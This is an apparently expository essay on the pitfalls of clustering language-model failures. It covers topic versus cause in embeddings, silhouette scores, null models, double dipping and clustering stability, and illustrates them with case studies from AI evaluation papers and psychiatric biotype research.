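Huang and colleagues try to reduce the influence of topic by joining a description of the error to each question before clustering. They want groups that reflect "how the model fails rather than merely what the input is about". Their system generates new questions from five public benchmarks and keeps those that the tested model gets wrong. A language model then compares each wrong answer with the correct one and writes the description.

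The question is still part of the text, however, so topic still has some influence on the grouping. One of the clusters for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting, a detail of a technique for studying molecules with unpaired electrons. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses of advanced models are becoming confined to narrow specialities. They may be right, since when a model fails because it lacks knowledge of a subject, the topic of the failures also identifies their cause. But their search method could also produce such a cluster. In one of its two modes, the system writes close variants of a question on the same topic. If the model fails on enough of them, they form a dense region, which HDBSCAN is designed to detect.

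The search may also explain why the system finds so many small clusters. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on the existing benchmarks formed 2 clusters with an average of 114 members, while the failures the system generated formed 11 clusters with an average of about 14. The paper describes the smaller clusters as finer and more diverse failure modes, but some could equally be groups of nearly identical questions.

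To test how much the clusters depended on HDBSCAN's settings, the team ran it with combinations of minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15 and several density settings. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster in at least one run, they calculated how often the pair was grouped together across all runs. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The paper describes these as consistently high, which is fair for 0.82, but 0.55 means that these pairs were together in little more than half of the runs on average.

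None of these runs changed the text that the system embedded, so the test can't show how much the clusters depend on the description. In the toy data, the best division is by topic at w = 0.6 and by cause at w = 0.4, but a developer who only repeated the clustering at w = 0.6 would never discover this. A more relevant test, based on the example of Michener's bees, would be to cluster the failures twice, once by question and once by error description.

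Human annotators also took an intruder test, in which they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 93% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters look coherent to readers, but weaker evidence that they reflect errors, because a reader can often spot an intruder by its subject. The team matched intruders for "topic difficulty" where possible, but this does not ensure that they came from the same topic.

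The system uses correct answers when it names a cluster. It pairs failures at the edge of the cluster with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, and a language model compares them to describe where the weakness begins. This probably makes the names more precise, but the system has already grouped the failures by then.

### Telling the model to ignore the subject

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* handles topic through the instructions in an analyst model's prompt. For each wrong answer, the analyst receives the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against the list and identifies the first major error. It then writes a summary and a short label. The prompt instructs the analyst to name a weakness in the tested model's "thinking", such as failing to recognise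 a fact, and discourages labels for technical slips such as choosing the wrong option.

Even the rule of describing each failure by its first error affects the groups. An answer that misreads the question and then makes an arithmetic mistake is recorded as a misreading, so a developer who wants to improve the model's arithmetic won't find it among the arithmetic failures.

The categories come from the labels alone. A language model reads the labels in batches, drafts a list of categories, revises it as more labels arrive and then assigns each label to one category. According to its prompt, category names should reflect "core capabilities, not domain-specific contexts", for example "Factual Error" rather than "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge".

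The team applied this method to about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of those that 83 models produced on 35 datasets, and sorted them into 17 categories. The most common was "Missing Required Element", with 15.6% of the failures, followed by misunderstandings of what the task required (11.5%) and errors in logical reasoning (9.1%).

None of the 17 categories concerns medicine, law or chemistry, but the prompt excluded subject-specific categories, so their absence is not evidence that models fail in the same ways across subjects. In terms of the toy data, the researchers tried to set w to zero. This is sensible for comparing general-purpose models, but a hospital might prefer the anatomical label, because ignoring the subject can hide where errors are concentrated. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, factual errors were unusually common in the health category, even more so than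 in history, and the researchers saw this only when they sorted the errors by subject again.

The list of categories covered 95.2% of the sampled failures. To test accuracy, they showed another language model a failure with its assigned category and one random alternative. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because a random alternative such as "Unit Conversion Error" will often be plainly wrong. Choosing between similar categories, such as "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Incomplete Reasoning", would be harder.

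After rewording the analyst's prompt, the researchers compared the old and new labels for 100 failures by hand. In 45 cases the labels expressed the same underlying idea, though one covered only part of the other, and in 30 they differed in how specific they were. In the remaining 25, the labels named different errors. The paper suggests this may be because one mistake can fit several descriptions. For example, the statement that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome could be labeled a factual error or a confusion between the roles of two molecules. Some of the 25 may therefore be two reasonable readings of the same failure. But the method allows only one category per failure, so a change of wording can still move a failure to a different category.

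The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. When the team reworded the prompt and used a larger sample, the new list matched the original with an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of new categories that match an original one with the share of original categories that the new list recovers. A smaller model given half the original sample reached only 0.69, mainly because it recovered 52% of the original categories.

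The researchers matched the lists by hand, and some of the matches are loose, such as "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". Even a perfect match would show only that the list stays the same when the wording changes. An instruction to sort the same failures by subject would presumably produce a very different list.

### Clusters that follow the task

*The Collaboration Tax* also looked for mechanisms, but its clusters group failures by task. It had a language model describe 700 failed conversations between pairs of agents, using a prompt that suggested no types of failure. The rule for choosing 16 clusters required one family of tasks to dominate each cluster, which guaranteed grouping by task. The extra weight on rare words also favoured this grouping, because words such as "triangle" and "wall" are rare overall but common in descriptions of particular puzzles. Two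 of the clusters are named "failed to verify triangle existence" and "failed to confirm wall layout".

The team banned "verify", "share", "communicate" and similar words to keep the names from becoming too vague. Otherwise, a model might have called every cluster a failure of verification. The ban made the names more concrete, although one "verify" still appeared, but it also tied them more closely to the details of each puzzle.

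To group the failures by mechanism instead of by puzzle, the researchers sorted the 16 clusters by hand into four stages from a theory of how speakers establish common ground. By their count, 280 descriptions belong to clusters about unsupported claims, 81 to clusters about failing to ask the partner, 234 to clusters about failing to combine what both agents know, and 105 to clusters about accepting an answer without rechecking it. The boundaries are not obvious from the names. For example, "Failed to confirm wall layout" counts as a failure to ask, while "moved without confirming layout" counts as a failure to combine information.

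The four stages do have some independent support. When the team added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompt, the pairs recovered about 38% of the performance they had lost by working together, with a wide margin of error. This is useful evidence for the theory, but the instructions would have worked just as well if nobody had clustered the descriptions.

### One collection, two lists

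Two clustering procedures can also produce different categories from the same text. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) grouped 14,648 research papers about the limitations of language models. The steps are much the same as for grouping the failures themselves. One language model extracted the passages that described a limitation, and another added key phrases. The team then ran two clustering procedures on this text.

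The procedure based on HDBSCAN put each paper in at most one group. The other procedure, LlooM, also began with clusters, but it used a language model to turn them into concepts and then assess every paper against every concept, so a paper could belong to several groups. These assessments in effect form a second description of each paper, which LlooM uses to decide membership.

On papers from major conferences, HDBSCAN produced 7 topics and LlooM produced 13. On a larger set of preprints, both produced 15, but many of the topics differed. Only HDBSCAN had topics for healthcare and code generation, and only LlooM had topics for overconfidence, sensitivity to prompt wording, and trustworthiness (its largest topic).

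Kostikova and colleagues grouped papers into topics with two methods and compared each topic with its closest counterpart from the other method, dividing the number of papers in both topics by the number in either. The average score was between 0.20 and 0.31, where 1 would mean identical membership. Large topics such as reasoning, hallucination and security matched better, scoring above 0.4. Some disagreement is unavoidable because one method allows several topics per paper and the other allows only one.

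The differences also affected conclusions about whether researchers were becoming more concerned about long texts. Among the preprints, the share of limitation papers about long texts fell significantly according to HDBSCAN but stayed flat according to LlooM. Among the conference papers, the share stayed flat according to HDBSCAN but rose significantly according to LlooM.

Two experts could apply either list reasonably well, so their judgements do not settle which list is better. They sorted 110 of the papers using the topics from each method. For HDBSCAN, their agreement with the algorithm was substantial on the conference papers (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderate on the preprints (0.55 to 0.59). For LlooM, it was about 0.6 and 0.5, measured on a different scale suited to multiple topics.

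The team relies on findings that both clustering methods support. This protects against the quirks of either method, but both used the same extracted passages, key phrases and embedding model. If the key phrases overemphasise some aspect of the papers, the two methods may agree for that reason.

### A diagnosis before the clustering

In each of these studies, a language model wrote at least part of the text that the algorithm compared. Its summaries usually add an explanation of what went wrong. For example, an agent's log may show that it returned a long list of genes, while Shaked and Nagisetty's one-sentence summary gives a loose cutoff as the cause. The analyst in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* has to go further and state what the tested model failed to recognise, although it sees only that model's output. The paper acknowledges that the output may give a partial picture of what happens inside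 the model.

Developers often need a guess about the cause, and without one the clusters may mostly follow topics. But clustering the guesses can't show whether they are right. Suppose a summariser describes each of the 800 toy failures as either "deferred to the user" or "invented a source", and gets a quarter of each kind wrong. The algorithm then returns two groups of 400, with zero distance within each group and a silhouette score of 1, the maximum, even though 100 of the failures in each group have the other cause.

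How tightly these failures cluster reflects how consistently the summariser words its summaries. A summariser that writes "misread the question" whenever the cause is unclear will produce a large, tight cluster of failures that may have nothing else in common. Using a second model to write the summaries would expose some of these errors, but not the ones that both models make.

It would help to record what happened and the suspected cause separately. For the toy failures, a developer could look up every source the model cited and note whether it exists. If a response in the "invented a source" group cites only real sources, or none, the summariser has probably misdiagnosed the failure.

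## Whether the data contain clusters at all

Failures may not fall into groups, however carefully a developer describes them. They can vary smoothly, as people's heights do, and a clustering algorithm will usually divide them anyway. Suppose 100 failures differ only in how overconfident the model sounded, and they are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. K-means with k = 2 cuts the scale in the middle, and a language model could accurately name the halves "mild overconfidence" and "severe overconfidence". But the two failures on either side of the cut are almost identical, and each differs much more from the failures at the far end of its own group.

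HDBSCAN gives some protection against finding false clusters because it can leave points unassigned. But a random sample from a distribution with no clusters still contains dense patches by chance, and with a small minimum cluster size the algorithm may return those patches as clusters.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make matters worse. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any method f that takes the distances d between items and divides the items into groups. He listed three properties that such a method might be expected to have:

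- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number β leaves the groups unchanged, so f(βd) = f(d).
- Richness: for every possible division of the items, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- Consistency: if no two items in the same group move apart, and no two items in different groups move closer, the groups stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method has all three properties, although a method can have any two. K-means with a fixed k lacks richness because it always returns k groups. A rule that links all failures less than 0.5 apart lacks scale invariance because doubling every distance breaks some of the links.

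Consistency is the most disputed of the three. Suppose a method puts all medical failures in one group. The distances are then changed so that the deferential failures nearly coincide, as do the failures with invented sources, but the two kinds stay as far apart as before. No distance within the group has grown, so consistency requires the method to keep all medical failures together, even though they now clearly form two groups.

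In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David reject the common reading that the theorem makes a general theory of clustering impossible. They apply the three properties to scores for groupings instead of to the methods that produce groupings, and show that the properties are compatible in this form. Consistency then requires only that the change not lower the old grouping's score, so another grouping may score higher after the change.

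Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoid the conflict differently, by letting the method return groups within groups. The medical failures can then stay one group, with the two kinds as subgroups. Infinitely many methods satisfy this version of the properties. Their results can differ, but each must include any group that is separated widely enough from the rest. The choice of method therefore matters most where the separation is weak.

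None of these results settles whether a particular collection of failures contains groups. Kleinberg's theorem is about how a clustering method behaves across all possible sets of distances. It is a reason for developers to state which property their method gives up, but not to doubt a wide gap in the data.

### The silhouette score

To judge a grouping of actual data, most teams calculate a silhouette score. For each failure i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever other cluster gives the smallest average. The failure's silhouette is

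s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all failures. It is near 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, near 0 when failures are about as close to another cluster as to their own, and negative when they are closer to the other cluster.

Dividing the eight toy failures, two of each kind, by topic gives two clusters of four. With the weight of topic at w = 0.7, each failure is at distance 0 from one identical failure in its own cluster and √0.3 ≈ 0.55 from the other two, so the mean distance a is about 0.37. It is √0.7 ≈ 0.84 from two failures in the other cluster and 1 from the remaining two, so the mean distance b is about 0.92. The silhouette is therefore (0.92 − 0.37)/0.92, or about 0.60.

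| Weight of topic (w) | Silhouette when divided by topic | Silhouette when divided by cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

At any one weight, the silhouette score is higher for the grouping based on whichever feature has more influence on the distances. A developer who chose w = 0.7 and another who chose w = 0.3 would both report 0.60 for unrelated groupings, one by topic and the other by cause. The score therefore can't help them choose between topic and cause. Dividing the failures into all four kinds would score 1 at any of these weights, but only because the toy failures of each kind are identical, which real failures rarely are.

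The 100 evenly spread failures are more troubling, because cutting them in the middle gives a silhouette of about 0.62, slightly higher than that of the toy data's real groups. A grouping scores well when it puts nearby points together, and any sensible cut through a continuous spread does that. The silhouette also needs at least two clusters, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, who used it to choose their number of clusters, could not have found that their failures form a single group.

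A low silhouette score is not conclusive either. Christian Hennig (2017), in *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user*, argues that no single number can sum up the quality of a clustering, because people want clusters for different purposes. Replacing each group with a typical member requires compact groups, but someone looking for natural patterns may accept a long, thin group if it has no gap inside and a clear gap around it. The silhouette penalises such groups, which HDBSCAN can find, because it averages distances over the whole group.

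### Null data and double dipping

Data without clusters can also have a high silhouette score, so analysts need to compare the real score with scores from null data. These are artificial data that resemble the real data in chosen respects but lack clusters. Analysts generate many null datasets, run the whole clustering procedure on each, and count how often the score is at least as high as the real one. If 30% of the null datasets score that high, the real score is poor evidence of clusters.

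An ordinary significance test for differences between clusters can't show that the clusters are real, because the clustering algorithm itself creates differences. In the overconfidence example, the algorithm put low scores in one group and high scores in the other, so the group averages are 0.25 and 0.75. The test would put that difference at about 17 standard errors, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. Statisticians call this double dipping, using the same data both to form a hypothesis and to test it. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) states that clustering "artificially enforces the differences" that the test then detects.

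In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 100 points drawn from a single two-dimensional normal distribution. They used an algorithm to divide each data set into three clusters, then tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The standard test produced far too many false positives.

Holding back half of the data does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one half and assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours. The test on the second half still failed badly because assigning the points had again sorted them by the values being compared. A team makes the same mistake if it finds clusters in January's failures, uses embeddings to assign February's failures to those clusters, and then shows that the groups have different embeddings.

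Their remedy is to compare the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. In principle, one could find these by moving the clusters closer together or farther apart and rerunning the algorithm each time. In one of their examples, the cluster means were 4 units apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters whenever the distance was at least 2.8. The distance of 4 should therefore be compared only with distances of at least 2.8, and among those it is much less surprising. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) provides a similar test for k-means.

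These tests assume bell-shaped noise, which text embeddings may not have. They also check only whether two particular clusters differ, while a comparison with null data checks whether any cluster structure exists. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of test. The true means of two clusters can differ even when there is no gap between the clusters. This would be the case for the two halves of the overconfidence scale if the scores contained no noise.

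### The biotypes of depression

In psychiatry, researchers later tested a reported set of clusters against a proper null model. In 2017, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues reported four "biotypes" of depression, subtypes defined by biology instead of symptoms alone. They had brain scans of 220 patients, with about 35,000 measures of how the activity of different regions varied together. They kept the measures most correlated with symptoms and combined them into two scores per patient, chosen to match the symptoms as closely as possible. They then clustered the patients on those two scores. They chose four clusters partly using the Calinski–Harabasz index, a measure of cluster quality that compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. The biotypes also predicted which patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

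Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same steps with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, anxiety or both. Three clusters gave the best result, with a silhouette of 0.34 and a Calinski–Harabasz index of 109. They then generated null samples, each with 187 points drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution in which the two scores had the same spread and correlation as in the real data. They clustered each null sample in the same way and kept its best score across the different numbers of clusters. About 19% of the null samples matched the real data's silhouette, and 45% matched its Calinski–Harabasz index.

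An earlier step had already gone wrong. The brain scores and symptom scores correlated at 0.99, but correlations that high were also common when the team shuffled the symptoms among patients and repeated the procedure. There were so many brain measures that the method could nearly always find a match. In patients left out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.07.

Drysdale's four biotypes may still be real despite this result. Dinga and colleagues studied different patients, many with mild or no current symptoms, and used a different questionnaire. Their clusters may also have failed to beat the null only because the sample was too small. Their stronger point is that the peak in a quality index that Drysdale and colleagues used to support four clusters also occurs in data with no clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had not tested their result against such data.

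Predicting treatment response successfully doesn't settle whether the data contain clusters either. Dinga and colleagues point out that response may change gradually along the two scores. Dividing patients into types would then make the predictions worse, because a small change in a patient's scores might move them across a boundary and lower their predicted chance of response from 80% to 20%.

Later studies have reported two, three or four subtypes of depression, according to the review *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* found significantly higher silhouette scores in patient data than in either bell-shaped or shuffled null data, both in the original patients and in a second set. But this held for both two and three clusters, so the test supported some structure in the data but did not determine the number of biotypes.

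The result also depends on the shape of the null data. A bell-shaped spread along a line has a silhouette of about 0.55 when split in the middle, while the even spread in the overconfidence example has about 0.62. The even spread could therefore score higher than a bell-shaped null without containing any gap. Scoring higher than a null rules out only one kind of featureless data, so an analyst should also try other kinds that are plausible for the material.

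### Grouping tasks by the models that fail them

*FailureScope* is the most detailed test case among the studies of AI failures. It ran 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks on 18 models and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task has a row of 18 passes and failures, and tasks with similar rows lie close together. This avoids much of the problem of clustering by topic, since a programming task and a history question can share a cluster if the same models fail both. The task's text also has a small influence, set by a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, a difference in text adds only 1/81 as much to the squared distance as an equal difference in results.

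The author tried six weights:

| Weight of text (α) | Silhouette | Clusters | Tasks left as noise | Clusters spanning several benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.21 | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 23.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 16.4% | 25.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% |

The same 1,253 tasks thus form between 8 and 25 clusters, and between 3% and 45% of them belong to no cluster. The stated rule was to select the weight by silhouette, but the chosen weight ranks fourth of six. The chosen minimum cluster size of 10 also departs from the rule, since its silhouette at the first stage of clustering was 0.082, while every tested size from 15 upwards reached 0.095.

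The departure may have been wise, because silhouettes at different weights measure different distances, as in the toy data, and are a poor basis for choosing a weight. The chosen setting also leaves out the fewest tasks. The author says that a smaller weight lumps together all the tasks that every model fails, while a larger one makes the pass/fail results count for too little. This is a reasonable preference for finer groups, but the figure of 25 clusters partly depends on it.

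The treatment of missing results has an even larger effect. Twelve models had no results on three benchmarks, and overall 55% of the pass/fail entries were missing. The author filled each gap with that model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gave 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. The other alternatives, including no filling at all, scored between 0.56 and 0.78. These high scores are probably due partly to which tests were run on which models. Half of the 1,253 tasks come from the three benchmarks that the twelve models lacked, so filling with zeros would give all of those tasks the same twelve entries and make them look alike.

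### A null that is too easy to beat

The author concedes that a silhouette of 0.119 is modest but defends it with a permutation test. The test uses a repeat run that produced 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140. It shuffles each model's passes and failures among the tasks, which preserves the model's pass rate but breaks any link between the models' failures, and then recalculates the silhouette. In 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085 and never reached 0.140.

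However, the test keeps the original cluster labels throughout, so nearly any clustering would pass it. The algorithm fitted those labels to the unshuffled data, and after the shuffle they have little to do with where the tasks lie. A task is then no closer to its own group than to the others, and with 23 groups, one of the others will usually be closer by chance, which explains the negative average.

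In the overconfidence example, if we keep the labels "mild" and "severe" fixed and shuffle the 100 scores among the failures, the silhouette drops from 0.62 to about 0. A thousand shuffles would almost certainly never get near 0.62, so the two groups would appear highly significant. But if we rerun k-means on the shuffled scores, it splits the same even spread in the middle and the silhouette is 0.62 every time, so the real data look exactly as clustered as the null data.

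The stated reason for keeping the labels is that 1,000 new clusterings "would dominate the experimental budget without changing the qualitative conclusion". The budget is a fair concern, but 99 shuffles would have been enough for a significance level of 0.01. The claim that the conclusion would not change assumes the answer that the test was supposed to provide.

Clustering each shuffle afresh would improve the test, but this kind of shuffle would still be a doubtful null. Suppose that tasks differ only in difficulty, which varies smoothly, and that stronger models pass harder tasks. The models' failures would then be strongly correlated, because nearly every model fails the hardest tasks. Shuffling would remove that correlation, so the real data would look more clustered than the shuffled data even though the tasks have no distinct kinds. The shared blocks of filled-in values could have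 the same effect.

Shuffling each column of the toy data leads to the opposite error. Topic and cause are unrelated there, so the shuffled data contain about the same four kinds in about the same numbers, and the real data would look no more clustered than the shuffled data. Shuffling columns tests whether the columns are related, not whether the rows form groups. Dinga and colleagues avoided the first of these errors by preserving the correlation between their two scores in the null data.

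*FailureScope* provides better evidence by predicting the failures of models that were not used in the clustering. It left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted in which clusters the left-out model would fail more than half of the tasks. Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for going by the majority of the other models. The AUC is the chance that a cluster the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted failure rate than one it mostly passes, so guessing would give 0.5.

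In a second experiment, the author estimated the order of the missing model's weaknesses from only 50 tasks. Choosing tasks to cover the clusters gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, against 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, the advantage disappeared (0.74, against 0.76 for spreading over the benchmarks). The comparison also favours the clusters, because the weaknesses being ranked are the clusters themselves.

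These results show that models fail in related ways and that one model's record helps predict another's, which is useful for testing new models. But a smooth scale of difficulty with no clusters would also allow such predictions, just as a smooth scale of brain activity could predict treatment response. Repeating the predictions with arbitrary groups of the same sizes would show how much the clusters contribute.

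### High scores from few columns

The same method produced much higher silhouettes on two other collections. For 363 conversations tested on five models, the score was 0.92, with six clusters and about 26% noise. The author warns that silhouettes from different collections are not comparable. One reason is that five pass-or-fail results can form only 2⁵ = 32 different rows, so many of the 363 conversations must have identical rows. Groups of identical rows get the maximum silhouette of 1.

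Random data can also produce a high silhouette score. If someone tossed five coins for each conversation, each of the 32 possible patterns would occur about 11 times, and grouping the conversations by pattern would give a silhouette of 1. The two largest clusters in the actual data, 162 conversations that every model failed and 42 that every model passed, make up 204 of the 267 clustered conversations. Most conversations in the first cluster were long and all those in the second were at the shortest length, so the two clusters could be the ends of a scale of difficulty.

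The smaller clusters are more interesting, though the evidence for some is weak. In one, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fails, and the author suspects a fault in the test set-up. In another, with 11 conversations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other four models 85% to 100%. The author treats this difference as real because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the reported intervals do (40% to 91.5% for Sonnet and 74.1% to 100% for a model that failed all 11). Even if they did not, the comparison would be double dipping, because the algorithm formed the cluster from the same passes and failures that are being compared.

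The third collection consists of simulated attacks on AI agents and has a silhouette of 0.71, calculated from only nine points, one for each combination of three attack types and three models. Each point has two values, the success rate according to a language-model judge and the rate according to a log of the agent's actions. For one attack type, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, while the log showed none. This is an important finding about the judge, but it is visible in a table of the nine points, and clustering adds little to it. Nine points are also too few for the silhouette to be strong evidence of clusters.

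### Tighter clusters in model errors than in human ones

Silhouette scores may also be high because language models write alike. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 exam answers by high-school students with 224 by language models to the same 14 mathematics problems. Human experts marked both sets, and the researchers clustered embeddings of the passages that had lost marks, 278 from students and 328 from models. The model errors had a silhouette score of 0.518 and the student errors 0.334. Model errors also lay closer to their nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 0.114 compared with 0.176 for student errors.

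Mao and colleagues conclude that models err in a few predictable ways, while students' errors are more varied. If so, model failures would be unusually well suited to clustering. But similar wording across the model answers could produce the same pattern. The 16 model answers to each problem came from only seven models, all given the same prompt to write as a student, and some models answered the same problem two or three times with little randomness. Several of their errors may therefore be near-copies. The 16 student answers presumably came from 16 people with their own writing habits.

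One of the team's own checks fits this explanation. When they removed the Qwen models, which were three of the seven, the silhouette of the model errors fell from 0.52 to 0.42, closing about half of the gap to the students. With a second embedding model, it fell less, from 0.49 to 0.45. The model errors remained more tightly clustered than the students' in both cases, so overlap within one family cannot fully explain the difference, but the four remaining models still shared a prompt.

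In another part of the study, the team did examine style by rewriting, in a standard format, 72 student answers that a language-model judge had marked badly. The judge still marked 89% of them badly. Rewriting also did not make the students' steps more predictable to a language model. These results suggest that style does not explain why judges struggle with students' work. But the team did not cluster the rewritten answers, so the results do not test the clusters.

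A fairer comparison would use one answer per problem from each of 16 unrelated models, with differently worded prompts. The difficulty is greater for developers who cluster a single model's failures, since all of their texts come from that model. They could remove near-copies before clustering and check how much the silhouette score falls.

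## What stability shows and does not show

A collection of failures may look more clustered than chance, but a developer also needs to know whether the same groups would appear in new data. Levine and Domany (2001), in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, imagine a scientist who records the weight and shade of her mice and finds two clusters. She may have two types of mice, or she may have one continuous population with a gap in the middle only because few of the animals she sampled happened to fall there. If it is one population, a second batch would probably fill the gap. A cluster in January's failures could likewise disappear in a fresh sample.

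Instability is the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples, as von Luxburg (2010) defines it in the overview *Clustering stability*:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C(S), C(S′))]

Here S and S′ are two samples of n failures from the same source, C(S) is the algorithm's division of S into K clusters, and d measures how much two divisions differ. E stands for the average over all the samples one might draw. Developers usually have only one collection, so they imitate fresh samples:

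1. Perturb the collection many times, by drawing random subsets or adding a little noise to the embeddings.
2. Cluster each perturbed version with the same settings.
3. Compare the clusterings in pairs, using the failures that both contain.
4. Average the distances.
5. Normalise the average, for instance by dividing it by the average for null data. Instability tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the data have none.

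A perturbation that is too large destroys real groups, while one that is too small gives the same result whatever the data look like. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) recommends adding noise rather than drawing random subsets, because subsets of a large collection are so similar that the clusters hardly change.

### Comparing two clusterings

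Suppose a developer adds four tool outages to the eight toy failures and clusters all twelve twice with k = 3. Both runs group the outages together, but the first divides the other eight failures by topic and the second by cause.

| Run 1 | Outages in run 2 | Deference in run 2 | Invented sources in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 0 | 2 | 2 |

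To compute the minimal matching distance, the developer pairs the clusters of the two runs so that as many failures as possible match, then takes the share that don't. The outages all match, but every way of pairing the other clusters leaves four of the twelve failures unmatched, so the distance is 4/12, or about 0.33.

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of failures instead:

ARI = (R − E) / (M − E)

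R is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average number of pairs that share a cluster in a single run. Here each run puts 18 of the 66 possible pairs together, so M = 18, and 10 pairs are together in both runs, so R = 10. Chance would give E = 18 × 18/66 ≈ 4.9, so the index is (10 − 4.9)/(18 − 4.9) ≈ 0.39. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 16 measures that Mourer and colleagues compared, this index worked best for choosing the number of clusters.

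R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes the statistician Christian Hennig's method, which scores each cluster separately. For each original cluster, the program finds the most similar cluster in the new run and computes the Jaccard score, which is the number of failures in both clusters divided by the number in either. The outages cluster scores 4/4 = 1, while the medicine and programming clusters each score 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The program averages these scores over about 100 perturbed samples. A cluster that scores 0.5 or less in a sample counts as dissolved in that sample. Clusters with an average score below 0.6 should not be trusted, those between 0.6 and 0.75 reflect some pattern but have doubtful membership, and those above 0.75 are stable.

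The separate scores are more useful here than the single index. They show that one of the three clusters reappeared intact, so the developer could reasonably keep it even though the adjusted Rand index of 0.39 looks poor.

### How a wrong grouping can be stable

Von Luxburg describes a theorem from Ben-David and colleagues about an idealised version of k-means that always finds the division with the lowest sum of squared distances. The real algorithm sometimes stops at a worse one. For this idealised version, instability falls to zero as the samples grow if a single division is best for the underlying population. If several divisions tie for best, usually because the data are symmetric, some instability remains however large the samples are.

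The theorem holds even when the number of clusters is wrong. Suppose the data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and the analyst chooses k = 2. The algorithm will merge the close pair in every large sample, so the result will be stable even though it is wrong.

Clustering the toy data can stably produce either of two incompatible divisions, depending on the weight w given to topic. Suppose a developer draws fresh samples of 800 failures from a model that produces the four kinds equally often. At w = 0.7, the k-means objective is about 60 for a division by topic and about 140 for a division by cause, so idealised k-means with k = 2 divides every sample by topic. At w = 0.3 it divides every sample by cause. At w = 0.5 the two objective values differ only by sampling variation, and k-means chooses each division half the time. Two samples then get different divisions half the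 time, and when they do, half of the failures are grouped differently, so instability is ½ × ½ = 0.25.

A developer at w = 0.7 and another at w = 0.3 could both report perfect stability, although their groupings are unrelated and neither separates the four kinds. A developer close to w = 0.5, where the grouping switches between cause and topic, could not tell this from the test. At w = 0.51 the costs are about 98 and 102, and sampling typically changes each by less than 1, so nearly every sample of 800 would divide by topic, while at w = 0.49 nearly every sample would divide by cause.

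Clusters cut from a continuous scale can be almost as stable. If k-means splits two samples of 100 failures in two, and overconfidence in each sample is spread evenly from 0 to 1, both cuts fall near the middle. On average, only about 3 failures in 100 land in different clusters under the two cuts. The adjusted Rand index is about 0.88, although the scale has no gap.

### What random starts add

von Luxburg thinks the theorem is too pessimistic about real k-means, which starts from randomly placed centres and can get stuck in different divisions on different runs. If the data contain two well-separated groups and the analyst asks for three, a suitable starting rule leads the algorithm to split one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest. This jumping between divisions reveals that there is a cluster too many.

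Random starts also help with the toy data at w = 0.7. Suppose the two centres start on failures of two different kinds, chosen at random. In a third of cases, the kinds differ only in cause. K-means then settles on the division by cause, even though a division by topic would have a smaller within-cluster sum of squares. In all other cases it divides by topic. Two runs therefore disagree with probability 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9, and the instability is 4/9 × ½ ≈ 0.22, so the developer would see that something is wrong with k = 2.

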